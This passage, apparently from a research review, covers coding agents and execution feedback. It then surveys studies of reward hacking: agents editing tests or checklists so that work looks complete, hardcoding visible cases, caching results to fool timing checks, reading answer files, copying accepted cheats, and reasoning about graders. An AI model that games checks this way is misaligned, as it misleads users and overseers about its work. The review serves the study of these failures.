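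DeepSeek's results look worse if we count only the 373 tasks where it stopped writing test files, where it gained 28 solutions and lost 49. But this subset partly selects for runs that had gone well, because with the original prompt DeepSeek solved 63% of the tasks where it wrote test files and 40% of those where it didn't. Some of those runs would go worse on any second try. DeepSeek had a net gain of ten solutions on the tasks where it had originally written no test file, which also suggests that chance played a part.

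### Runs without code execution

Lin and colleagues restricted code execution. They gave the first 100 problems from each of the two benchmarks to three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one condition, the researchers told the agent in the prompt not to run tests or project scripts, and they left out the packages that the project needs to run. The agent could still search, read and edit files and evaluate simple Python expressions. Three other conditions discouraged execution to different degrees, and a fifth set no limits, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

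| Agent | Benchmark | Solved without execution (%) | Solved with unlimited execution (%) | Solved only without | Solved only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 | 64 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64 | 67 | 6 | 9 |
| Codex | Lite | 74 | 73 | 4 | 3 |
| Codex | Verified | 73 | 75 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13 | 14 | 4 | 5 |

The two commercial agents scored an average of 1.25 percentage points higher with unlimited execution. If we treat their 400 pairs of attempts as independent, the 95% interval is about −2 to +4 points. A large benefit on these problems is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

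Claude Code did not fully follow the prompt in the condition without execution, where it tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task and got a usable result about 0.4 times, compared with about five when it had no limit. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified runs with the test commands blocked. Claude Code solved 63% of the problems, four percentage points fewer than with unlimited execution, so the forbidden runs evidently don't explain how well it did without feedback. In the original condition without execution, it used less than half as many tokens and took about half as long as with unlimited execution.

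The conditions with a limited budget are harder to interpret. OpenCode did best when its prompt allowed one test run, solving 14% of the Lite problems and 17% of the Verified ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that a weak model benefits from a small amount of execution, because more test output crowds its context window. But the budget was only a request, and OpenCode did not follow it. It attempted about 13 test runs per Lite task with a budget of one, compared with 11 with no limit, so its advantage must have come from something else. It submitted a patch on 74 of the 100 Lite tasks with the one-run prompt and on only 50 with no limit, so the prompt may have led it to finish more tasks.

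Lin and colleagues also looked for conditions under which execution helps and found no clear ones. They expected it to help more with larger fixes. On Verified, execution helped Claude Code by 6.5 points when the developers' fix changed one place in the code and by 8 points when it changed two or three. When the fix changed four or more places, Claude Code solved six of 13 problems without execution and three with it. Execution helped Codex slightly on the simplest fixes and not at all on the others. Lin and colleagues say these results refute the idea that feedback becomes more useful as bugs become more complex, but 13 problems are too few to refute it.

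### Why the effect is so small

Agents can probably fix many of these bugs by reading the code. In a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that the developers' fixes changed about 17 lines on average. Some bug reports nearly contain the solution. One is titled "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and the fix adds a check for a missing username or password before the query. Agents also usually find the right file without running code. On the problems that Claude Code and Codex failed with and without execution, they edited at least one of the correct files in 84% to 91% of cases, and execution changed this by less than two percentage points.

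First attempts are also strong. The commercial agents made only one edit in 54% to 66% of tasks. On those tasks, the results of running code could at most give the agent evidence that its patch was good enough.

When agents did check their patches, the checks often missed the fault. Lin and colleagues looked at problems that the agents failed in both conditions. Among those where the agent ran tests after its first edit, Claude Code had at least one passing run in 81% of cases, and Codex did in all 52. That is a loose standard, but passing tests were clearly often misleading. EXECCRITIC gives the best evidence that feedback can improve results on SWE-bench Verified when the tests are good enough. Its trained repair agent gained 9.3 points when it could revise against the benchmark's own tests.

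The official tests have faults too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flawed problems outside the audit. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so an agent could write a correct fix, check it thoroughly and still fail. Some of the reassurance that appeared false in Lin and colleagues' data may therefore have been justified.

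Flawed tests also leave fewer problems where feedback can help. Claude Code failed 36 of the 100 Verified problems without execution. If 16 of those had flawed tests, the three-point gain from execution would be about 15% of the remaining 20. The real number of flawed problems could be quite different, but a small change in the total can be a larger share of the problems an agent has a fair chance of solving.

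Memory is another explanation, because a model that can recall the fix has little to learn from a failed test. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others about the problems, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the descriptions. GPT-5.2 recalled the database fix above from a short piece of the bug report. On another problem, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't clearly call for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the release notes that a later version of Django had introduced it.

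Lin and colleagues offer two arguments against memory as the main cause. First, Claude Code wrote the same patch with and without execution in only 24% of cases, and Codex in 1%. This makes word-for-word recitation unlikely, but a model could remember which function to change, or the general idea of the fix, and write it differently each time. Second, the Qwen model's training data ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared. This is weak evidence, because Verified is a subset of a benchmark released in 2023, and the fixes were public before that. The size of the memory effect remains unknown.

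Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark as flawed, though the organisation had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%. Epoch's runs block network access and delete the later history of each repository so that agents can't look up the fix, but a model could still remember it from training. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating from an audit that about 30% of those tasks were also broken.

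Weak tests are the best supported of these explanations, because EXECCRITIC changed the tests and measured the result. Easy bugs and strong first attempts fit the records well, but neither study varied them.

### Deciding whether a bug exists

Running code should help more when the agent has to find out whether there is anything to fix. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified with the developers' fixes already applied, so the correct response was to leave the code alone. Agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, often without trying to reproduce the bug.

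For two models, the researchers then removed the working environment and the repository's history. The share of tasks where the model correctly left the code alone fell from 65.0% to 50.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Both drops are larger than the overall differences Lin and colleagues found for the commercial agents, which were at most four points. But the history included the commit that fixed the bug, so the experiment doesn't show how much of each drop came from losing that commit and how much from losing an easy way to run the code. Agents could also still install the missing packages themselves.

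Agents also failed to act on evidence they could easily have obtained. With the environment and history available, telling the models to reproduce the bug first made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. When the prompt added that they could leave the code unchanged if the bug was gone, Sonnet correctly did so in 80.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 88.5%, so they had evidently needed permission to act on a failure to reproduce the bug. The same prompt made them too passive on other tasks, where an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug. Sonnet left that code unchanged 81% of the time, up from 71%, and GPT-5.4 mini 94%, up from 77%.

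### Computation tasks

Data analysis and numerical work should also depend on running code, since an agent can rarely work out the answer by reading a script. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared 93 such tasks with 100 editing tasks from SWE-bench. Claude Code and Codex worked with their usual tools, with a command line but no editing tools, or with a single tool that executes code. With the single tool, their success rates were within three percentage points of those with the cheapest alternative.

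Restricting Claude Code to the execution tool cut its costs by 25% on computation tasks. On editing tasks, its costs rose by 14%, which was not statistically significant, and it produced 40% more output, partly because it had to write a script for every edit. Codex's costs on editing tasks fell by 20%. All three sets of tools let the agent run code, so the similar success rates don't show how much it needs to. Measuring that would require computation tasks with execution removed, which Yang and colleagues didn't include.

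### Making programs faster

It is much harder for a programmer to see which line of code takes up most of the running time than to see that a line is wrong. In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to speed up code in real Python projects without breaking it. After each submission, up to a limit of five, their scaffold ran the program and prompted the agent to improve the code further. It could report the running time, the results of relevant tests, and a summary from a profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time.

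The table shows how often GPT-5.1 produced a correct patch that achieved at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. The researchers excluded patches that their cheating detector flagged. GSO and SWE-fficiency-Lite are collections of about 100 tasks each.

| Feedback from the scaffold | GSO (%) | SWE-fficiency-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary agent, one run) | 19.6 | 26 |
| None (best of five ordinary runs) | 26.5 | 68 |
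| Running time | 29.4 | 46 |
| Running time and tests | 20.6 | 46 |
| Running time and profile | 34.4 | 57 |
| All three | 39.2 | 74 |

The full system beat the best of five ordinary runs at less than half the cost, even though the hidden tests were used to pick that best run, so extra attempts alone don't explain its success. But the ordinary agent used a different scaffold, which makes comparisons within the loop better controlled. There, adding the profile to running times and test results raised the score by 18.6 points on GSO and by 28 points on SWE-fficiency-Lite.

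One task was to speed up a text-replacement function in NumPy, a library for numerical computing. GPT-5.1's first two patches made the program 1.4 and then 2.4 times as fast. Profiling still showed that the program spent most of its time creating a separate object for each piece of text. The third patch replaced that process with new code in C, a faster language, and reached 5.6 times the original speed. The next profile showed a repeated length calculation, and removing it raised the speedup to 5.9 times. Each measurement gave the model information about the program that it had apparently not worked out from the source code.

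These results measure the value of better evidence and of a scaffold that doesn't let the agent stop early, not the effect of removing execution, because the ordinary agent could also run code and use a profiler. With instructions on how to use a profiler but without the loop, the agent scored only 16.7% on GSO and 44% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. In a smaller trial, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) gave Claude Code, running a Qwen model, a profiling tool for systems made of many connected programs. The agent's average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, but this was a single run, and performance on one system got worse.

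Interpreting feedback for the model doesn't always help. *PerfAgent* used a second model call to summarize the profile, but in *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote correct graphics kernels more often when it received raw compiler errors (37%) than when another component rewrote them as diagnoses (30%).

How much feedback helps also depends on what the model already knows. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, had models revise kernels over several rounds of feedback. The share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results generally rose when the models wrote in CUDA, a common language for graphics chips, but fell from round to round when they wrote in TVM IR, a much rarer one. A model that hardly knows a language may misread its error messages and break working code.

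Redko and colleagues also removed the code. A model had 50 tries to find the lowest point of an unknown function, and saw only the points it had tried and their values. These models had between 120 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, far more than Kwon and colleagues' main model, and they did respond to bare scores. After ten random points on a simple bowl-shaped function, each model's next guess was always closer to the best point so far than to any other. But on problems based on physical systems, the models explored only about 22% of the space on average, while CMA-ES, a standard search algorithm, covered 71% and won 60 of 100 comparisons. The models easily beat CMA-ES on functions with many low points, where a nearby one was usually good enough. They seem to just try to improve on the best result so far, which meets the theory section's criterion of moving towards higher values but not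 its criterion of exploring for information.

### Measurements of code structure

Agents also respond to measurements unrelated to whether the program works. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. After each turn that changed code, the scaffold listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and asked the agent to bring them under the limit. A control group received the same instructions after each turn but no measurements. The four models, which included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, built or extended whole programs.

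Agents that received the reports returned to most of the listed functions. On SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own program through several versions, they re-edited 87% to 94% of them, and nearly all met the limit by the end. For GPT-6 Luna, functions with complexity above 10 accounted for about 70% of the code's complexity when the agent got only the reminder, and under 1% when it got the reports. Correctness on hidden tests did not clearly change for any model, though one analysis suggested a small loss on SlopCodeBench when agents received reports on both complexity and test coverage.

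This is good evidence that strong agents use a measured signal within an episode. It is weaker evidence that they have learned to seek such signals, because the prompt specified what to lower and the report listed the functions to change. For Claude Haiku 5.5 on SlopCodeBench, the reminder alone cut the share of complexity in such functions by 38 percentage points, and adding the measurements cut it by another 4.5.

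Agents mostly lowered the number by splitting long functions into shorter ones. When the researchers merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, three of the models kept 8% to 18% of their improvement on SlopCodeBench. Shorter functions may still be easier to read and test, so this isn't necessarily cheating.

In *PerfAgent*, when the only feedback was the average time over repeated runs, 18 of the agents' 100 patches for SWE-fficiency-Lite triggered the cheating detector. Most of these saved the result of the first run, or some other state, and reused it in later runs, which lowered the average without making the program faster. After Deng and colleagues changed the measurement to time only the first run, the number of flagged patches fell to three.

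## Experiments in which the visible signal conflicts with the real task

A wrong test can show whether a model is debugging or pursuing visible results. If a test for the remainder problem expects 13 instead of the correct 12, a model that is debugging should trust the problem statement and print 12, while one that pursues visible results should print 13.

A model could also try to print whatever output it predicts the hidden grader will reward. That would be 13 if it predicts that the grader uses the same faulty test, and 12 if it predicts that the hidden tests are correct.

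| What guides the model | Output if it expects the grader to use the faulty test | Output if it expects correct hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | 12 | 12 |
| Visible tests | 13 | 13 |
| Beliefs about the grader | 13 | 12 |

During RLEF's training, hidden tests penalized programs that just copied a visible answer, so its models had some reason to expect hidden tests to be correct. Most conflict experiments don't vary what the model believes about the grader. They can show that a model satisfied the visible signal at the expense of the task, but not whether it was pursuing the visible result itself or a reward it expected to follow.

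### Reflection on a low score

In an early experiment of this kind, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024, *Honesty to Subterfuge*) gave four OpenAI models tasks in which only a dishonest action earned a high reward. In one task, the model could score well only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research work looked complete. The experiment used a loop much like Reflexion's. After a low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, was asked to reflect on how it could improve, and tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections in context.

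GPT-4o mini never gamed the checklist task in 10,000 independent attempts, but it did so in about 2% of 512 series of attempts with reflection. Extra tries alone can't explain this, because a model that games a task less than once in 10,000 attempts would hardly ever do so in a short series. More capable models gamed the task more often. GPT-4o did so in 0.2% of single attempts, and the highest rate with reflection was 97% of series.

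McKee-Reid and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini on successful attempts from such series. In two of three training runs, the resulting model sometimes rewrote the function that computed its reward, which never happened when the training data came from single attempts. These cases were very rare, and the training was small in scale.

The experiment showed that feedback can lead a fixed model to a dishonest strategy that it would almost never find on its first try. The reason is less clear. Honest work could not earn a high reward, so asking the model to improve after a low reward was close to telling it to find something that could. Some models also seem to have misunderstood the task, since they tried to finish the remaining work on the checklist even though they were told in the prompt that it was too late.

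### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, explicitly told models which to follow when the tests conflicted with the task. They had a language model alter the tests in two ways for 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench Verified problems. The "one-off" version changes one expected output to a wrong value. The "conflicting" version adds a check that contradicts an existing one, for example by requiring the same function call to return both 4 and 5. For the SWE-bench problems, they confirmed that the developers' own fix failed the altered tests.

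The model was instructed to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to write code just to pass them. A pass therefore almost always means the model broke its instructions, by tampering with the tests or by writing code that treats them as a special case. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

A model could sometimes pass a one-off task in good faith, by taking the wrong test as a sign of what the user wanted. One task was to replace outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority over the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and called it backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse. Passing a conflicting task is harder to explain this way, because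 no sensible reading requires one value to equal two different ones. GPT-5's 54% on those tasks is therefore better evidence that a model will pursue a passing result for its own sake or for an expected reward.

The cheating rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt told them only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. With the strict prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. So the models tended to satisfy the tests without being asked to, but a few sentences in the prompt nearly eliminated that tendency in GPT-5 on these tasks.

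Zhong and colleagues also compared a single submission with repeated submissions, in which the model was shown which tests had failed and could try again. The figures are averages over all the models.

| | Single submission | Repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, original SWE-bench tasks | 80% | 83% |
| Cheated, conflicting SWE-bench tasks | 33% | 38% |

Feedback on submissions thus increased cheating slightly more than it increased honest success. But most of the cheating didn't require that feedback. The models could read the test files from the start and run them from a command line, so even a model allowed only one submission could discover the contradiction and try out a workaround before submitting. The five-point rise therefore measures only the effect of further official verdicts.

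An option to give up had a much larger effect on some models. When the scaffold let a model flag a task for human attention and end the episode, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. A model whose only goal was to pass the visible tests would have no reason to use this option, so much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 seems to have come from the scaffold's repeated requests for another submission. However, a model whose goal was a grader's approval might use the option if it interpreted the instruction as a sign that doing so would be approved.

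### Visible cases that leave things out

Tests can also be correct but incomplete, which is more common in practice. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to build or improve other AI agents to meet a written requirement. The coding agents could submit versions of their work and receive scores and feedback on a few visible cases. The researchers then froze the result and tested it on held-out cases.

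Eleven of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of the eleven had written the two visible cases into its code. Overfitting explains only part of the gap, because the held-out cases deliberately covered parts of the requirement that the visible ones left out. A builder that worked honestly on the visible cases and ran out of time or skill would also do badly on the held-out cases.

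The tasks that involved improving an existing agent allow a cleaner comparison, because the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Some of this gap is a selection effect, because the evaluation kept the version with the highest visible score, which favours versions that scored well by luck even if the builder ignored its feedback. But in 14 of 25 such runs, the builders' work also showed direct evidence of fitting to the visible cases. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote separate instructions for each category of visible task and chose among them by keyword. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones.

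These builders behaved as if the visible score were the goal, but they weren't especially good at pursuing it. In eight of ten runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features to an existing agent, the final version still violated a requirement that the feedback had named. The visible cases also helped in a separate test on two tasks, where giving a builder two of them instead of none raised its held-out scores by 34.3 and 29.3 points. Adding two more cases brought no further improvement.

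### Shortcuts discovered over several games

A model that has learned a reinforcement-learning procedure should find a shortcut by exploring and then keep using it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in text games. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, gives the model a simulated file system with planted shortcuts, such as a file that contains the answer. Software can record whether the model used one, so no judge has to interpret its behaviour.

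In one experiment, models played series of ten Wordle games and kept the full record of earlier games in context. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the answer file. After that, they nearly always opened it again. Two other models, from the Qwen and Kimi families, never used the shortcut in this setting.

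Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive", but simpler explanations also fit. Once a model has found the file, its context contains the location, so using the file again takes less effort. The model may also be repeating its own earlier actions, as models in other experiments repeated programs from the record regardless of how the programs scored. And some of the difference between games before and after the first use is a selection effect, because most games that follow a cheat come from series played by a model prone to cheating. Falsifying the results of earlier games would help show whether the win itself mattered.

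In another experiment on the same benchmark, models used shortcuts more often as the games got harder, which is consistent with models turning to shortcuts when honest play fails. (In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, but every task there was impossible to pass honestly.) A further experiment raised the stakes by promising the model a reward for winning and punishment for losing, or by threatening to replace it if it failed. This made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated less, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trying to get as much reward as possible. They may have suspected a test. Explicitly forbidding the shortcuts reduced their use but did not eliminate it.

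### Cheating that starts during feedback rounds

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines what happens when a model has seen another model's cheat and then fails in an honest attempt. The researchers first trained small open models by reinforcement learning with a weak checker that programs could fool, and some of the models learned to fool it. They then showed other models up to ten programs written by those that had learned to, all for different problems, and asked them to solve a new problem. A program counted as a cheat only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak checker and failed a strict one.

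If the first program failed, the model received the error messages and could revise it. The table gives results for models that had seen ten programs from a cheating 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Model | First programs that cheated (%) | Initially failed episodes with a cheat during feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4 | 59.9 |
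| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never copied the exploit at first but often used it after failing. Evaluating only their first programs would have missed this. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a successful cheat ends the episode, so the second column covers only problems where the model failed without cheating. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 probably falls because the model had already cheated on the problems where it was most inclined to. In the second column, models also had several chances to cheat per episode, and some models had few problems left.

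Feedback seems to have increased cheating substantially only when the model had an example of cheating to follow. In a related experiment, one model wrote a plan and another wrote the program, which it could revise after each failure. When the planner had no history of cheating, the other models used one of the known exploits on at most 1% of the problems, even with the same kind of feedback. When the plan came from the cheating Qwen model, Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated on 4.7% of problems with one attempt and on 15.1% when it could revise its program.

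This looks like a response to reward in one important respect, because after its honest program fails, the model moves towards an example that passed. But the failure message could also lead a model that was only imitating examples to look elsewhere in its context for a solution. Comparing real error messages with a bare request to try again would help to separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of extra attempts.

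### Copying an accepted cheat

The most thorough experiments on this question vary whether a cheating program is labelled as accepted or rejected. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test. The instructions forbade code that treats test inputs as special cases, and allowed agents to stop and report the problem. In most of the 17 experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' programs, which the software had labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheating program, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

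Imitation is an obvious explanation, since Kwon and colleagues had found that models copy programs in their context with little regard for the score. Vaid tested this explanation by keeping the cheat the same and changing what the agents learned about it. The rows below come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The "acceptance rule" is a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

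| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat and no acceptance rule | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No cheat, but the acceptance rule | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A cheat with no label and no acceptance rule | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A cheat labelled accepted, with the acceptance rule | 81 of 84 (96%) |
| The same, but an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% of 168 |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 59 of 172 (34%) |

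The third row supports imitation, because most agents cheated after seeing a cheat that nobody had approved. A further experiment with networks of 256 agents and no labels also supports it. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so an example can supply a method even when the agent doesn't reuse the text.

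But imitation can't explain the second row, because those agents had no cheat to copy. A single sentence about how the software judged their work raised cheating from 6% to 44%. The labels also had a large effect when agents did see a cheat, so information about what earns acceptance influenced these agents with or without an example.

Most agents copied a cheat that the automatic system had labelled rejected, and a third still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection, but a third is far below 94%, which suggests that a credible rejection helps considerably. The continued copying also doesn't prove that the agents ignored reward. They could run the visible tests themselves and see the "rejected" method pass, so they had some reason to doubt the label.

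The agents may also have taken acceptance as permission, which is the explanation Vaid favours. An agent might want to follow the rules but take an accepted cheat as a sign that nobody enforces the rule it broke. In one variation, the record stated that the test was faulty but still showed the cheat as accepted. An agent that only wanted acceptance would have had as much reason to cheat as before, yet GPT-4.1 cheated 44% of the time instead of 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 32% instead of 61%. The drop for GPT-5.6 Luna was smaller, from 95% to 81%. At least two of the models had apparently treated acceptance partly as evidence about what the task required or allowed.

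The 94% result is therefore not evidence for imitation alone. The example showed the agents how to cheat and gave them some of the motive, and its acceptance added to that motive, either as a reward to pursue or as permission. A learned reinforcement-learning procedure would discover the cheat by trial and error, which these agents did not do. They also gave their own results no special weight. Of 84 agents, 72 repeated the accepted cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, and all 84 did when it came from a teammate.

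The effect lasted beyond the first problem. Some agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on what was in the context. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

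### Reasoning about graders

The acceptance rule changed behaviour because the agents were told how the software would judge them. Models can also form beliefs about how they will be judged without being told. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined o3's written reasoning at several stages of training for "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story in the prompt. Metagaming became more common during part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training.

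One test gave the model an impossible programming task. A late version of the model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, and whether they would catch its workaround for the requirements. Metagaming appeared in 62.1% of runs of this task at the end of capabilities training and in 58.3% of runs with the released model. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the overall increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. Over the same period, models more often searched their working environment for a grader.

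A model can think about a grader without obeying it. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its answers to a survey, reasoning about reward and oversight increased during training, but the rate of misaligned behaviour ended close to where it had started. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, so measuring the influence of such beliefs requires changing them and observing what the model does.

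### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

The simplest way to change a model's belief about its grader is to put the new claim in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a companion post to the main paper, describes a case in which a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test and do what the user asked because it expects the real grader to reward that.

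In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research avoid this problem by changing the model's belief through training. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. High scores alone don't count as reward-seeking, in line with Turner's argument that a model can earn reward without having any concept of reward.

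The method trains a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that present a false claim as fact. The documents might say, for example, that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds lists with comprehensions, a compact one-line form, than to code that uses ordinary loops. They describe only how the grader scores code and never show a model acting on that information, so the trained model has no examples of the behavior to imitate.

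One such belief isn't enough. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may want to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. The researchers saw the second kind of inference in early trials. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, decided that the leadership must support the law, and changed its code accordingly. The documents therefore give the grader and another authority, such as users or the leadership, opposite preferences. A second copy of the same model learns the reverse. The grader gap is

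$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of outputs with feature $f$, such as comprehensions. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers the alternative, and in the second term their preferences are swapped. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of about zero. One that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −100.

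A raw gap has little room to grow when a feature is already very common or very rare. For averages over different features, the researchers therefore use log-odds. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates in the formula above, the log-odds gap is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

For example, rates of 87% and 9% differ by 78 percentage points, or about 4.2 in log-odds, while rates of 40% and 24% differ by 16 percentage points, or about 0.7 in log-odds.

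The method measures how beliefs about graders influence a model's behavior, not whether the model adapts within an episode. Extra training instills these beliefs by changing the weights before the episode begins, and the measurement doesn't require feedback or a second attempt. Neither a large grader gap nor the absence of one shows how well a model can improve by debugging between attempts.

### The grader's growing influence

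Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in its capabilities training, before safety training. They used three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. These choices have no right answer, so a model has little independent reason to favor one option. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for every combination of style choice, direction and pair of authorities. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

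Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The grader's gap clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a test involving a promise, but results were mixed on a set of realistic programming exercises and on tasks with an ethical dilemma.

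In the promise test, the model must assure a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its programming task without the tool. For this test, the documents set task completion against honesty instead of one coding style against another. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
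|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. So believing that the grader rewards completion mostly preserved its existing behaviour, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, probably because they discussed promises and honesty so much. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report.

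The most direct link to coding feedback comes from models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning to pass unit tests, and which learned to pass by changing the tests. For one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the tests or the tricks the models had learned, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain the increase. Training that rewards passing tests by any means can apparently strengthen a general tendency to do what graders reward.

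Højmark and colleagues also checked whether their method could identify a known goal. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it succeeded for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

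### Objections to the method

Later versions of o3 might simply be better at learning or recalling the documents. The flat gaps between the other authorities don't alone rule this out, because better recall would enlarge an existing preference for the grader but leave a near-zero preference near zero. The researchers considered this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning, but found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

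The documents about one authority may also be more convincing than those about another. One about the grader presents comprehensions as a sign of expertise and reports that code with them passes 96% of quality checks, while one about the leadership presents a preference for double quotation marks as a matter of company values. A model might follow the grader's preference because it treats that preference as better evidence of what good code looks like. The researchers balanced the documents for length and tone but can't rule out such differences. A fixed difference could bias the size of the gap at any one point in training, but it can't easily explain why the gap grows.

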